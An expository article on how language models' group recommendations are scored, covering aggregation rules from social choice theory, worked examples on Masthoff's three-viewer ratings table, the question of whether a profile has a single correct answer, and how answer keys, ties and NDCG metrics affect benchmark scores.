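# Scoring language models' group recommendations against one aggregation rule or several

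## Group decision tasks and the rules that settle them

Group recommendation is the task of choosing something that several people will share, such as a film for a household or a restaurant for a group of colleagues. The system knows roughly what each person thinks of each option, usually as ratings, and has to return one option or a ranked list for all of them. When tastes differ, it needs a procedure for combining the ratings, called an aggregation rule, or an aggregation strategy in the recommender literature. Many of these rules come from social choice theory, which the philosopher Christian List describes in *Social Choice Theory* as the study of collective decision procedures. The field also covers elections, committees and courts.

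Group recommendation is older than language models. In *Group modeling* (2004), Judith Masthoff found three main systems that adapted to groups, each using a different rule. MusicFX chose background music for a company fitness centre, PolyLens recommended films, and INTRIGUE suggested sights to tourist parties.

Language models now make group recommendations in ordinary conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a feature that puts friends or colleagues in one chat with the model, and suggests using it to find a restaurant that suits everyone. Laguilles's *Zest launches AI restaurant concierge for group chats* (2026) reports on a newer service that only recommends restaurants. It joins a text thread, weighs the participants' tastes and proposes places to eat.

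Researchers reduce the task to numerical ratings. The full table of every member's rating of every option is called the preference profile. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, gave language models four anonymous users' ratings of 25, 50 or 75 anonymous items and asked for a top ten. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, limited the task to two users and five options and asked for a single joint recommendation.

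### Three viewers and ten programmes

Masthoff's paper contains a profile small enough to work through by hand. John, Adam and Mary are watching television together and have ten items to choose from. Ratings run from 1 (really hate) to 10 (really like). The last three columns are calculated from the first three.

| Item | John | Adam | Mary | Sum | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
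| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 21 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 5 | 18 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 7 | 22 | 6 | 9 |
| E | 10 | 7 | 9 | 26 | 7 | 10 |
| F | 9 | 9 | 8 | 26 | 8 | 9 |
| G | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 5 | 6 |
| H | 8 | 9 | 6 | 23 | 6 | 9 |
| I | 10 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| J | 8 | 8 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 8 |

Masthoff picked these numbers so that different rules would give different results. John and Mary have similar tastes, Adam often wants the opposite, and item A tests the case where two people love something the third hates. The table therefore doesn't show how often rules disagree in real groups.

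### The rules

In a group of n members, rᵢ(a) is member i's rating of option a. Six rules recur in research on group recommendation, and *Algorithms for Group Recommendation* (Felfernig, Atas and colleagues, 2018) gives formulas for all of them.

| Rule | Which option it picks | Result for the ten items |
|---|---|---|
| Additive Utilitarian (ADD) | highest r₁(a) + r₂(a) + … + rₙ(a) | E and F tie at 26 |
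| Least Misery (LMS) | highest min{r₁(a), …, rₙ(a)} | F, with 8 |
| Most Pleasure (MPL) | highest max{r₁(a), …, rₙ(a)} | A, E and I tie at 10 |
| Approval Voting (APP) | most members i with rᵢ(a) > t, for a set threshold t | varies with t |
| Majority rule (MAJ) | highest "most common rating" among r₁(a), …, rₙ(a) | A, alone or in a tie |
| Fairness rule (FAI) | members take turns; member i adds the remaining option with the highest rᵢ(a) | E, F or A comes first, depending on who starts |

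ADD sums all the ratings, which gives the same order as averaging them because everyone has rated everything. It ignores who gave each rating. Masthoff notes that a viewer with unusual tastes can lose every time. The bigger the group, the less that viewer's ratings affect the total. INTRIGUE used a weighted version in which some subgroups, such as children and disabled visitors, counted for more.

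LMS scores each option by its lowest rating. PolyLens used it on the theory that a small group going to the cinema is as happy as its least happy member. Item A comes last under LMS because Adam rated it 1, whatever ratings John and Mary give it. Felfernig and colleagues note that the winner may be something nobody hates but nobody much likes, and that a minority can dictate to a large group. As a compromise, MusicFX removed any option that someone had rated below a minimum, then averaged the ratings for the rest. With a minimum of 4, this removes A, C and I from the table and leaves E and F tied for first.

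MPL does the opposite of LMS and scores each item by its highest rating, so Adam's 1 for A and his 3 for I make no difference. Both rules often produce ties. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) reports this for randomly generated groups. For example, if eight people give random whole-number ratings from 0 to 10 to fifty items, on average more than half of the items will get at least one 10, and MPL cannot separate them.

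MAJ has a misleading name, since no one votes. It scores an option by its most common rating. In an example from Felfernig and colleagues, an option rated 5, 2 and 2 scores 2 and loses to one rated 3, 3 and 4, which scores 3. In Masthoff's table, A scores 10. But six of the ten items have three different ratings, so whoever programs the rule has to decide how to score them. A is the sole winner if they use the lowest of the three ratings, but ties with E and I if they use the highest.

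FAI makes most sense for a sequence of items. The idea is that people can tolerate something they hate if they also get something they love. In Masthoff's illustration, John chooses first and picks E, the one of his three favourites that the others dislike least. Adam picks F by the same reasoning, then Mary picks A. If there is time for only one item, though, FAI lets whoever chooses first decide for the group.

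Three older ideas from voting theory look only at the order in which each person ranks the options.

- Plurality: each person votes for a favourite, and the option with the most votes wins. John has three favourites, so Masthoff lets people vote for every item they rate highest, and A wins with two votes.
- Borda count: an option earns points for its place in each person's order, here from 0 for last to 9 for first, with tied options sharing points. F wins with 20½, ahead of E on 19 and A on 17.
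- Condorcet winner: an option that a majority prefers to each of the others in turn. Nothing in the table strictly qualifies. A and E each beat F by two viewers to one, but they draw with each other, because Mary prefers A, Adam prefers E and John is indifferent. Masthoff counts both as winners under a looser definition that accepts "preferred or equal".

F has the best Borda score, but two of the three viewers prefer both A and E to F. In the eighteenth century, Borda and Condorcet disagreed about elections of this general kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* finds good arguments on each side.

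### Where the approval threshold sits

APP is really a family of rules, one for each threshold. Masthoff works out two members of the family, counting ratings above 5 and then ratings above 6 as approval. Carrying the exercise up the scale gives this:

| A rating counts as approval if it is above | Approvals for the leader | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | D, E, F, H and J tie |
| 6 | 3 | E and F tie |
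| 7 | 3 | F |
| 8 | 2 | A, E and F tie |
| 9 | 2 | A |

Each person's ratings are the same in every row. Voting theorists like approval voting because it tends to favour moderate options that few people strongly dislike, and it does so here with a threshold of 6 or 7. With a threshold of 9, it selects the most divisive item in the table. APP doesn't account for how far a rating falls short of the threshold, so Adam's 1 for A lowers its score no more than a 9 would have.

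APP's result can also depend on whether ratings equal to the threshold count. Felfernig and colleagues describe APP as counting evaluations "above" a threshold, but their formula also counts those equal to it. D, H and J each have one rating of exactly 6. With a threshold of 6, counting only higher ratings returns E and F, while also counting ratings of 6 returns all five.

### Comparing one person's 7 with another's

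Most of these rules do arithmetic on different people's ratings, which only makes sense if a rating means something similar from one person to the next. Masthoff imagines Pete, who is always negative, and Tim, who likes everything, so a 7 from Pete may be higher praise than a 9 from Tim.

The rules differ in how comparable they need people's ratings to be. ADD needs a point to be worth the same to everyone, since it lets a one-point gain for John cancel a one-point loss for Adam, but it doesn't need their scales to start at the same place. Adam never gives a 10. Suppose this is only because he rates slightly low, and someone corrects for it by adding a point to each of his ratings. E and F still tie under ADD, now at 27. The correction does change the result under LMS, which compares one person's level with another's. E's lowest rating, Adam's 7, becomes 8, while F's lowest, Mary's 8, doesn't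 change, so F no longer wins outright but ties with E. MPL's three-way tie grows to seven, since B, D, F and H now have a 10 too. APP needs the threshold to mark the same degree of liking in everybody, and MAJ treats two people's 8s as the same opinion.

The correction doesn't change the plurality, Borda or Condorcet results, because Adam's order of preference is the same. The drawback is that these rules ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. Adam's rating of 1 gives A no Borda points, and a 2 would also have given it none.

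Masthoff suggests normalising ratings to deal with people like Pete and Tim. One common way is to stretch each person's ratings so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. When the table is normalised this way, ADD picks E alone, by 2.625 to 2.607, while LMS ties E with F. Masthoff also suspected that, within each person's scale, the step from 9 to 10 means more than the step from 6 to 7, and proposed converting the ten ratings to −25, −16, −9, −4, −1, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. Summing the converted numbers gives E 45 and F 41. Multiplying the original ratings, which is another established rule, gives F 648 and E 630. The tie at 26 can therefore break either way, depending on assumptions that can't be tested from the ratings.

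Economists have long argued over whether such comparisons between people are legitimate. Blackorby and Bossert, in a handbook chapter, defend them as the most promising way around Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can have every property one would want. An experiment can also simply stipulate that the comparisons are valid. The synthetic profiles in Du's study do this by putting both users on one 0-to-10 scale with the same stated meaning.

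### Options that can be ruled out, and item A

A Pareto-dominated option is hard to defend however the rating scales are interpreted. An option is Pareto-dominated if there is another that no member rates lower and at least one rates higher. E dominates I because John likes them equally and Adam and Mary both prefer E. F dominates B, C, D, G, H and J. These comparisons use each person's ratings separately, so the problem with Pete and Tim's ratings does not affect them.

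ADD can't pick a dominated option, because the option that dominates it has a higher sum. LMS, MPL and APP can pick one only as part of a tie, as MPL does with option I. MAJ can pick one as the sole winner. Suppose five people rate one option 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and another 6, 5, 4, 1, 1. The second dominates the first, because two people rate it higher and the other three rate both the same. But MAJ picks the first, because its most common rating is 4 and the second's is 1.

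Removing the dominated items leaves A, E and F. E and F are easy to defend. A is the only item that both John and Mary rated 10, and any switch away from it makes Mary worse off. Plurality picks A, as does APP if the approval threshold is high enough, but A ranks sixth under ADD and last under LMS. Masthoff strengthens the objection to A with a hypothetical case in which A keeps its ratings of 10, 1 and 10 while every other item gets 9 from all three viewers. A is then a Condorcet winner, but she argues that it still shouldn't top the list because of the misery it causes the second viewer.

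Suppose a language model reads this table and answers A. If the prompt said to apply ADD, the model has made a mistake, because 21 is less than 26. Du calls this kind of task rule execution, and it is easy to mark. But three people who want something to watch will probably just ask for a suggestion, without saying how to weigh Adam's enjoyment against John's and Mary's. It is then unclear whether A is a wrong answer.

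## Whether a set of preferences has one right answer

Whether A is a wrong answer depends on what makes an answer right. The right answer may be the one that matches a fact the group is trying to find. It may be whatever results from a rule that meets reasonable conditions, such as treating everyone alike. Or it may be enough that the group accepted the procedure. An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another, as when a jury follows the accepted procedure perfectly but convicts an innocent person.

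### Votes as evidence

*Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) contrasts two views of why people vote differently. The eighteenth-century founders of voting theory thought voters were judging which option was best and sometimes got it wrong. Most modern theorists think voters want different things and need a fair compromise.

Condorcet's jury theorem belongs to the older view. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the members of an odd-sized group judge it independently, each with the same chance of being right, above one half but below 1. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

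If three people are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With five people the figure is 68.3%, and with 101 it is about 98%. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and larger groups do even worse. These figures assume that people judge independently. List points out that if everyone copies a few opinion leaders, the group is only as reliable as a handful of people.

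On this view, better judges should get more votes. Young imagines a central bank committee in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. With one vote each, the majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best judges alone. The ideal weights are proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is a member's accuracy. Each of the two best judges then gets about 5.4 times as many votes as each of the others, and the committee is right 92.7% of the time. This weighting wouldn't make sense for a group choosing a film, because John isn't a better judge than Mary of what Adam likes.

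With more than two options, someone has to specify how voters make mistakes. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) start from a noise model, which gives the probability of each possible vote given each possible correct answer. They then find the answer that would make the actual votes most probable, the maximum likelihood estimate. Doing this for every possible set of votes produces a voting rule, so the noise model determines the rule.

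"Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators" proves that every rule that awards points by rank, including plurality and Borda, picks the option most likely to be best under some model of how voters make mistakes. With three options, the paper's model for plurality assumes that each voter ranks the best option first with probability 1/2, second with probability 1/4 and last with probability 1/4. For Borda, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Under these models, choosing Borda over plurality therefore means assuming that a voter who doesn't rank the best option first is more likely to rank it second than last.

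This claim can matter a great deal. In an example that Young uses to explain Borda's rule, 21 people rank three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Y | Z | X |
| 7 | X | Z | Y |
| 6 | Z | Y | X |
| 1 | X | Y | Z |

X has the most first-place votes, with 8 to Y's 7 and Z's 6. Under the plurality noise model, the votes are twice as probable if X is best as if Y is best, and four times as probable as if Z is best. Z has the highest Borda score, with 26 to Y's 21 and X's 16. Under the Borda noise model, the same votes are 1,024 times as probable if Z is best as if X is best.

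A small change in voters' accuracy can change which option is most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, found that Condorcet was wrong to think that an option with a majority over every other must be the most likely to be best, and that Borda's rule is sometimes the better guide. In one of Condorcet's own examples, 81 voters compare three candidates: 41 prefer Peter to Paul, 60 prefer Peter to Jack and 69 prefer Paul to Jack. Suppose that every order of the candidates is equally likely beforehand and that voters compare each pair independently. Peter is then most likely to be the best candidate if voters judge each pair correctly 52% of the time, but Paul is if they do so 51% of the time.

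Some rules don't fit any noise model with independent votes. Under such a model, if two sets of votes each favor the same answer, the combined votes should favor it too. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes those votes on, fails this test. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example in which one candidate wins in each of two groups of 13 voters but is eliminated first when the groups vote together. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) states more generally that, among rules that pick winners, treat all options alike and let a large enough group outweigh a small one, only those that award points by rank can be maximum likelihood estimates. For approval ballots, *Evaluating approval-based multiwinner voting in terms of robustness to noise* (2020) derives approval voting for committees by assuming that voters classify each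 candidate correctly with the same probability, above one half.

Ratings work the same way. If each rating is an option's true quality plus an independent error drawn from the same bell curve, the best estimate of that quality is the average rating, which leads to ADD. If people only overrate, and their errors follow an exponential distribution, the best estimate is the lowest rating, which leads to LMS. If they only underrate, the best estimate is the highest rating, which leads to MPL.

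All of this assumes that an option has a quality people can be wrong about. Adam gave item A a 1 because he would hate watching it, not because he misjudged something that John and Mary saw more clearly. In Young's examples, by contrast, the people share a goal, such as company directors who all want the most profitable chief executive. Friends also share a goal when they want the quickest route home or a restaurant that is open on Mondays.

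### Conditions on the rule

If there is no fact to find, one can instead list conditions that any acceptable rule should meet and see which rules are left. For two options this works very well. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule, with a tie when the votes are equal, is the only rule that meets all of these conditions:

- It gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats all voters alike.
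- It treats both options alike, so that if everyone switches sides, the result switches too.
- If some voters switch to an option and nobody switches away from it, the result never moves against that option, and if there was a tie, that option now wins.

In the proof, all voters count alike, so only the number of votes for each option matters. Both options also count alike, so equal numbers must give a tie. Switching one vote then breaks the tie, and more votes for the same side can't reverse the result.

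Suppose only items A and G are on television tonight. John and Mary prefer A and Adam prefers G, so A wins by two votes to one. But May's theorem is about votes, and the table contains ratings. If John had rated A only 7 and Mary only 6, one point above their ratings for G, A would still have two votes. But A's ratings would add up to 14 and G's to 17, because Adam prefers G by five points. List describes a relevant result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey, which says that a vote between two options gives the highest total utility only if each person's vote counts in proportion to how much they stand to gain or lose.

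With three or more options, no rule based on rankings does as well as majority rule does with two. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), the theorem concerns procedures that turn a finite group's rankings into one group ranking. If there are more than two options, no such procedure meets all five of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
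- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

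Comparing options in pairs by majority vote meets every condition except social ordering. If three people rank three options X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so there is no consistent ranking. Borda's rule always gives a ranking but breaks independence. Suppose one person ranks four options W-X-Y-Z and two others rank them X-W-Y-Z. With four points for first place, down to one for last, X beats W by 11 to 10. If the first person moves X to the bottom, W wins by 10 to 9, although nobody has changed which of the two they prefer.

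Arrow's theorem, which comes from the same social choice theory that gave group recommender research its rules, does not prove that no rule is best, even for rankings. Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five of his conditions, but someone who finds the independence condition unreasonable can still think Borda's rule is best. He also required the procedure to handle every combination of rankings, which real groups may not need. For example, majority voting never produces a cycle if the options lie along a line, such as cold, warm and hot porridge, and each of an odd number of people likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The theorem also does not show how often a rule goes wrong.

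The theorem takes rankings as inputs, so it doesn't apply to ratings on a shared scale. Its five conditions still make sense when ratings replace rankings, and several rules meet all of them. ADD meets them because it always gives a ranking, puts one option above another if everyone rates it higher, lets no single member dictate the result, and orders any two options using only their own ratings. LMS, MPL and a rule that compares median ratings also meet them, as long as the group has at least three members. MAJ doesn't, because it can pick an option that everyone rates lower than another, such as one rated 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1 over one rated 5, 6, 7, 2 and 2.

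This depends on the shared scale. Arrow thought that comparing one person's utility with another's made no sense. Amartya Sen later extended Arrow's framework to numerical utilities and proved that the impossibility remains if the numbers are meaningful for each person separately but not comparable between people. Arrow's result therefore still applies unless we accept that Adam's 7 can be compared with Mary's 8. Even then, several rules are possible, and we need a reason to choose between them.

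### Sum or minimum

Part of the answer depends on which comparisons between people are meaningful. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) studies this for utilitarianism, which ranks options by total utility as ADD does, and for leximin, a refinement of LMS. Leximin compares the lowest ratings first, then, if those are equal, the second-lowest, and so on. Items D, H and J in Masthoff's table all have a lowest rating of 6, so they tie under LMS, but leximin ranks them H, J, D.

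Both rules treat everyone alike, meet the independence condition and satisfy a stronger Pareto condition, under which a Pareto-dominated option always ranks below the option that dominates it. They differ in which changes to the ratings leave the group's ranking the same:

| Change to the ratings | Utilitarianism | Leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Add a different amount to each person's ratings | same ranking | ranking can change |
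| Put everyone's ratings through the same formula, keeping their order | ranking can change | same ranking |
| Multiply all ratings by one positive number and add one amount to all | same ranking | same ranking |

If the sizes of gains and losses can be compared between people but levels cannot, the change in the top row makes no difference. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that a rule that ignores such changes and meets the shared conditions must be utilitarian. Items E and F show why. Under the shared conditions, it doesn't matter who gives which rating, so one can sort each option's ratings. Each person's scale can start anywhere, so one can also subtract a different number from each place in that order.

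| Step | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from John, Adam and Mary | 10, 7, 9 | 9, 9, 8 |
| Put each list in order | 7, 9, 10 | 8, 9, 9 |
| Subtract 7, 9 and 9 from the three places | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Put each list in order again | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The lists are now identical, so the rule must rank E and F equally. If the sums had differed, repeating these steps would have left the option with the higher sum ahead in at least one place and behind in none, so the rule would have had to rank it higher under the Pareto condition.

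The middle row of the earlier table describes the opposite situation, in which levels are comparable but the sizes of gains are not. We can tell that Adam is worse off than John, but not whether Adam's gain is bigger than John's loss. Suppose one option gives two people ratings of 3 and 4, and another gives them 2 and 10. The step from 2 to 3 looks much smaller than the step from 4 to 10, but a suitable formula could make it larger, so the rule can't weigh one step against the other. D'Aspremont and Gevers added a condition called separability, which means that people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the result. They then proved that when two people disagree, nobody else is affected, and the same one is worse off whichever option wins, the rule must always side with the worse-off person or always with the better-off one. Always siding with the better-off person leads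 to leximax, a refinement of MPL. They added one more condition simply to exclude leximax, which leaves leximin.

Most people who use a shared 0-to-10 scale would say that both levels and gains are comparable, as in the bottom row. D'Aspremont and Gevers left open which rules would then meet the remaining conditions, and Deschamps and Gevers answered this in 1978. List reports their result that the rule is either leximin or a version of utilitarianism, and these versions can differ in how they break ties between equal sums.

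Separability rules out the median rule, which meets all of Arrow's conditions and would pick item A, whose median rating is 10. Under the median rule, a viewer who doesn't mind which of two programmes they watch can change which one wins. Suppose one viewer rates the programmes 9 and 6, another rates them 3 and 5, and a third rates them equally. If the third viewer rates both 1, the medians are 3 and 5 and the second programme wins. If the third viewer rates both 10, the medians are 9 and 6 and the first programme wins.

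Someone who accepts the shared scale and all of these conditions can say that A is a wrong answer for the ten-item table, because it loses under both utilitarianism and leximin. F is a safe answer, since it has the joint highest sum and wins under leximin. But the conditions can't settle a choice between only A and G, because A wins under utilitarianism by 21 to 17, while G wins under leximin because Adam rates G 6 and A only 1.

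Still more rules are possible if the scale has a meaningful zero. In *Welfarism and Interpersonal Comparisons*, d'Aspremont writes that judging options by people's welfare leads to several criteria, each requiring different comparisons. One is prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, for example by adding the square roots of the ratings. If the scale in Masthoff's table had a meaningful zero, that sum would put F narrowly ahead of E.

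### Whether the highest sum is simply correct

A utilitarian can reply that A is the right choice over G because it gives the group more enjoyment, everyone's enjoyment counts equally, and nothing else matters. Lehtinen defends a version of this position in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*. He argues that comparing different people's utilities is legitimate when evaluating voting rules. He also rejects judging rules by conditions, because once people vote strategically, any condition that separates one rule from another fails. This second argument is weaker against a test in which the researcher supplies the ratings and nobody votes.

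John Harsanyi gave the best-known formal argument in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group prefers whatever everyone prefers. Then the group must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the group must also treat people alike, and their utilities are measured on a common scale, the weights are equal.

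Self-interest can also be a reason to favor a particular rule. List describes the Rae–Taylor theorem, which says that majority rule gives each person the highest expected utility in votes between two options when everyone has the same amount at stake and is equally likely to prefer either option. Similar reasoning supports adding up ratings in a group that meets every week, since people who lose out on one evening will probably gain on another. This argument is much weaker for Adam if John and Mary nearly always agree with each other.

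The main objection is that the sum ignores who gets what. D'Aspremont and Gevers trace this to the comparisons that utilitarianism uses. If people's levels of utility can't be compared, one can't tell who is worst off, so there is nothing to take into account. On a shared scale one can tell, and ignoring who is worst off is a moral choice. Peter Diamond raised a related objection to Harsanyi in 1967. If two people want a single concert ticket equally, giving it to one outright has the same expected total as tossing a coin, so Harsanyi's assumptions make the two equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was fairer. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) defends the approach Diamond attacked, which is to judge such decisions by their final outcomes. But from that approach Fleurbaey derives versions of maximin (the rule behind LMS) and leximin, as well as a variant of Harsanyi's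 theorem, so answering Diamond doesn't establish that the sum is right.

The moral case for LMS is also open to doubt. John Rawls, the philosopher most associated with putting the worst-off first, was concerned with basic goods such as income and opportunities, and it isn't obvious that his reasons apply to sitting through a television programme one dislikes. For small decisions that a group makes often, with different people losing out each time, the utilitarian case seems stronger.

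Even so, utilitarianism alone doesn't turn a table of ratings into an answer key. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent people's preferences between gambles. John rates E 10, H 8 and D 6. For these ratings to be utilities in this sense, he would have to be indifferent between watching H for certain and tossing a coin between E and D. If steps near the top of the scale are worth more, as Masthoff suspected, people's ratings aren't utilities of this kind, and E and F no longer tie. Two utilitarians can therefore disagree about the answer key. Stipulating what the numbers mean, as Du does, removes that disagreement, but it doesn't give anyone who cares about the worst-off a reason to accept the sum.

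### Accepted procedures and settled cases

Groups often avoid these arguments by agreeing on a procedure. If John, Adam and Mary take turns choosing and tonight is Mary's turn, A is the right answer because it is her favourite. The procedure doesn't have to be the best way to find the truth or maximise enjoyment. Young considers twelve jurors, each right 60% of the time, who convict only when they are unanimous. If guilt and innocence are equally likely, their verdict is correct barely more than half the time. A simple majority would be right about two-thirds of the time, even counting a 6–6 split as a failure. A legal system may still require unanimity because a false conviction is considered much worse than a false acquittal.

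A preference profile contains none of this information, so Du's experiment varies who controls the choice of rule. If asking a model for a suggestion meant accepting whatever it suggests, every answer would be right and there would be nothing to score. A single answer key needs a more definite basis, and any one of the following is enough.

- The question has a factual answer that everyone is trying to find. If the researcher knows the fact, it is the answer key, and no aggregation rule is necessary. If not, the noise model determines the rule, and the researcher needs evidence about how people go wrong.
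- There are two options, each person has one vote, the group accepts May's conditions, and the votes aren't equal. With only two people, this condition holds only when they agree.
- Everyone has the same favourite. ADD, LMS and MPL all pick it. APP may put it in a tie, and MAJ can reject it, but that is a reason to distrust MAJ.
- The group, the law or the prompt has already fixed the rule. The model's task is then rule execution, and its answer is right if it matches the result of that rule.
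- All the rules that anyone involved is prepared to defend pick the same option. The researcher can then compute the answer key with any of them, without deciding which is correct.

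## How an answer key is built from one rule

Once a researcher has chosen a rule, building the answer key takes a few lines of code. The small profile below, from *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* by Waterschoot and colleagues, is enough to follow a test from start to finish.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Second user | 10 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

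1. The researcher makes a profile, either by drawing ratings at random or by taking several people from a dataset of real ratings and treating them as a group.
2. A script applies the rule to the profile. Under ADD, the sums here are 14, 9, 5, 14 and 16, so the key is item 5.
3. The model receives the same ratings as text, with or without a description of the rule, and returns one option or a ranked list.
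4. A second script compares the model's answer with the key.

The simplest score is top-one accuracy, the share of profiles on which the model's first or only choice matches the winner in the answer key. For this profile, a model gets the point for answering "item 5" but not "item 4".

The model is involved only in the third step. The researcher makes several decisions in the other steps, and some of those decisions change the score even if everyone accepts the rule.

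### Ties

Under MPL, items 1 and 4 tie with a highest rating of 10. Many programming languages have a function that returns only the first position of the largest value in a list. A script that relies on it will put only item 1 in the key and mark item 4 wrong.

Ties like this are common in small profiles. When two people give five items random whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, two or more items tie for first place in 12% of profiles under ADD, 17% under LMS and 36% under MPL. If the key holds only one winner, a model that applies the rule perfectly and names one of the tied winners at random will lose the point on at least half of the tied profiles.

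Waterschoot and colleagues kept every tied winner in the key and told the models to list all the winners. They then counted an answer as correct if it shared at least one item with the key, on the grounds that a group only needs one good recommendation. This is reasonable, but it rewards long answers. In Masthoff's ten-item table, where E and F tie under ADD, three ways of scoring give different results:

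| Answer | At least one item in common | Exactly the same items | Share of the answer that is in the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | right | wrong | 100% |
| E and F | right | right | 100% |
| All ten items | right | wrong | 20% |

With the first method, a model could get a perfect score by listing every option every time.

A prompt that asks for approval voting also has to state the threshold and whether a rating equal to it counts as approval. Otherwise a model can apply the rule correctly and still give an answer that differs from the key.

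### Ranked lists

Top-one accuracy ignores everything below first place. For ranked lists, researchers often use NDCG@10, which stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten positions. Each item has a gain, a number for how good it is according to the key. If g₁ is the gain of the item the model puts first, g₂ the gain of the second and so on, then:

DCG@10 = g₁/log₂2 + g₂/log₂3 + … + g₁₀/log₂11

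NDCG@10 adds up the gains of the first ten items in a list, counting the first in full, the second at 63% and the tenth at 29%. It then divides this total by the total for the best possible list, so a perfect list scores 1.

Suppose a model ignores the ratings in Masthoff's table and lists the items alphabetically, from A to J. If each item's gain is the sum of its ratings, the list earns 21 for A, 18 × 0.63 for B, 13 × 0.5 for C and so on, for a total of 92.95. The best order earns 100.59, so the alphabetical list gets a high score of 0.92. Even listing the items from worst to best, the reverse of the key, scores 0.87. Scores stay high because every list contains all ten items, and even the worst item has a gain of 13, half that of the best.

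The gains don't have to be sums. Trattner, Said and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Group Recommender Systems*, use a textbook example in which an item has a gain of 1 if the group's average rating is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The same two lists do much worse with gains of this kind:

| Gain of each item | Alphabetical list | Worst-to-best list |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of its ratings | 0.92 | 0.87 |
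| 1 if its average rating is above 7, otherwise 0 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 1 if its average rating is 7 or above, otherwise 0 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The last two rows differ because item A averages exactly 7 and comes first alphabetically. All six scores come from the same rule and the same ratings.

The denominator can vary too. Trattner and colleagues divide by the score of a list in which every position holds a relevant item, even if the group has fewer relevant items than the list has positions. One of their example groups has two items, only one of which is relevant. The best ranking puts that item first, but it scores only 0.61 with their formula. Dividing by the best achievable total, as above, gives 1.

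### A test that names the rule

In May 2025, Waterschoot and colleagues tested whether language models could execute an aggregation rule, so a single answer key was appropriate. They generated 1,000 groups with 2, 4 or 8 members and 5, 10, 25 or 50 items, so each group had 10 to 400 ratings. The ratings were random, and the users and items had meaningless labels.

Each group was randomly assigned one of four rules (ADD, LMS, MPL or APP), because testing every rule on every group would have taken too long. Four models then had to name the winner from a prompt that included an explanation of the rule. The models were small enough to run on a local computer, ranging from 7 billion parameters (Mistral) to 14 billion (Phi4).

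| Model | Accuracy | Average number of items listed |
|---|---|---|
| Phi4 | 0.83 | 2.36 |
| Mistral | 0.73 | 3.80 |
| Llama | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| Gemma | 0.56 | 2.02 |

The keys held 2.87 items on average, and only Mistral listed more than that. Mistral was the most accurate model on profiles with 100 or 200 ratings, and Waterschoot and colleagues think its long lists may be part of the reason. Phi4's accuracy is easier to trust because its lists were slightly shorter than the keys. Phi4 was nearly perfect on profiles with up to 80 ratings, but all four models did worse on profiles with 100 or more.

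Across the four models, accuracy was 0.82 for MPL, 0.69 for APP, 0.62 for ADD and 0.58 for LMS. MPL may be the easiest rule to apply, since the model often only has to find a 10, but it is also the easiest to get right by luck. In a group of eight, so many items tie at 10 that a model picking one of fifty items at random would be right more than half the time under MPL, compared with just over 2% of the time under ADD. The four accuracy figures don't correct for this, so they are a poor guide to which rule the models understood best.

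Waterschoot and colleagues then tried to improve Phi4's accuracy on the 245 groups with fifty items, where it had been only 0.57. Accuracy changed little when they asked for an explanation along with the answer (0.59) or replaced the item numbers with film titles (0.53). Adding three solved examples to the prompt, one for each group size, raised accuracy to 0.85. With the examples, Phi4 scored 0.93 on profiles with 100 ratings, 0.92 with 200 and 0.71 with 400.

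The layout of the ratings also mattered. The standard prompt listed all the ratings for item 1, then all those for item 2, and so on. The alternatives listed each user's ratings together or used a table with one row per user. The first three columns of figures below show Phi4's accuracy with each layout. The last two come from a separate run in which Phi4 had to rank its top ten.

| Ratings in the profile | Listed by item | Listed by user | Table | NDCG@5 | NDCG@10 |
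|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
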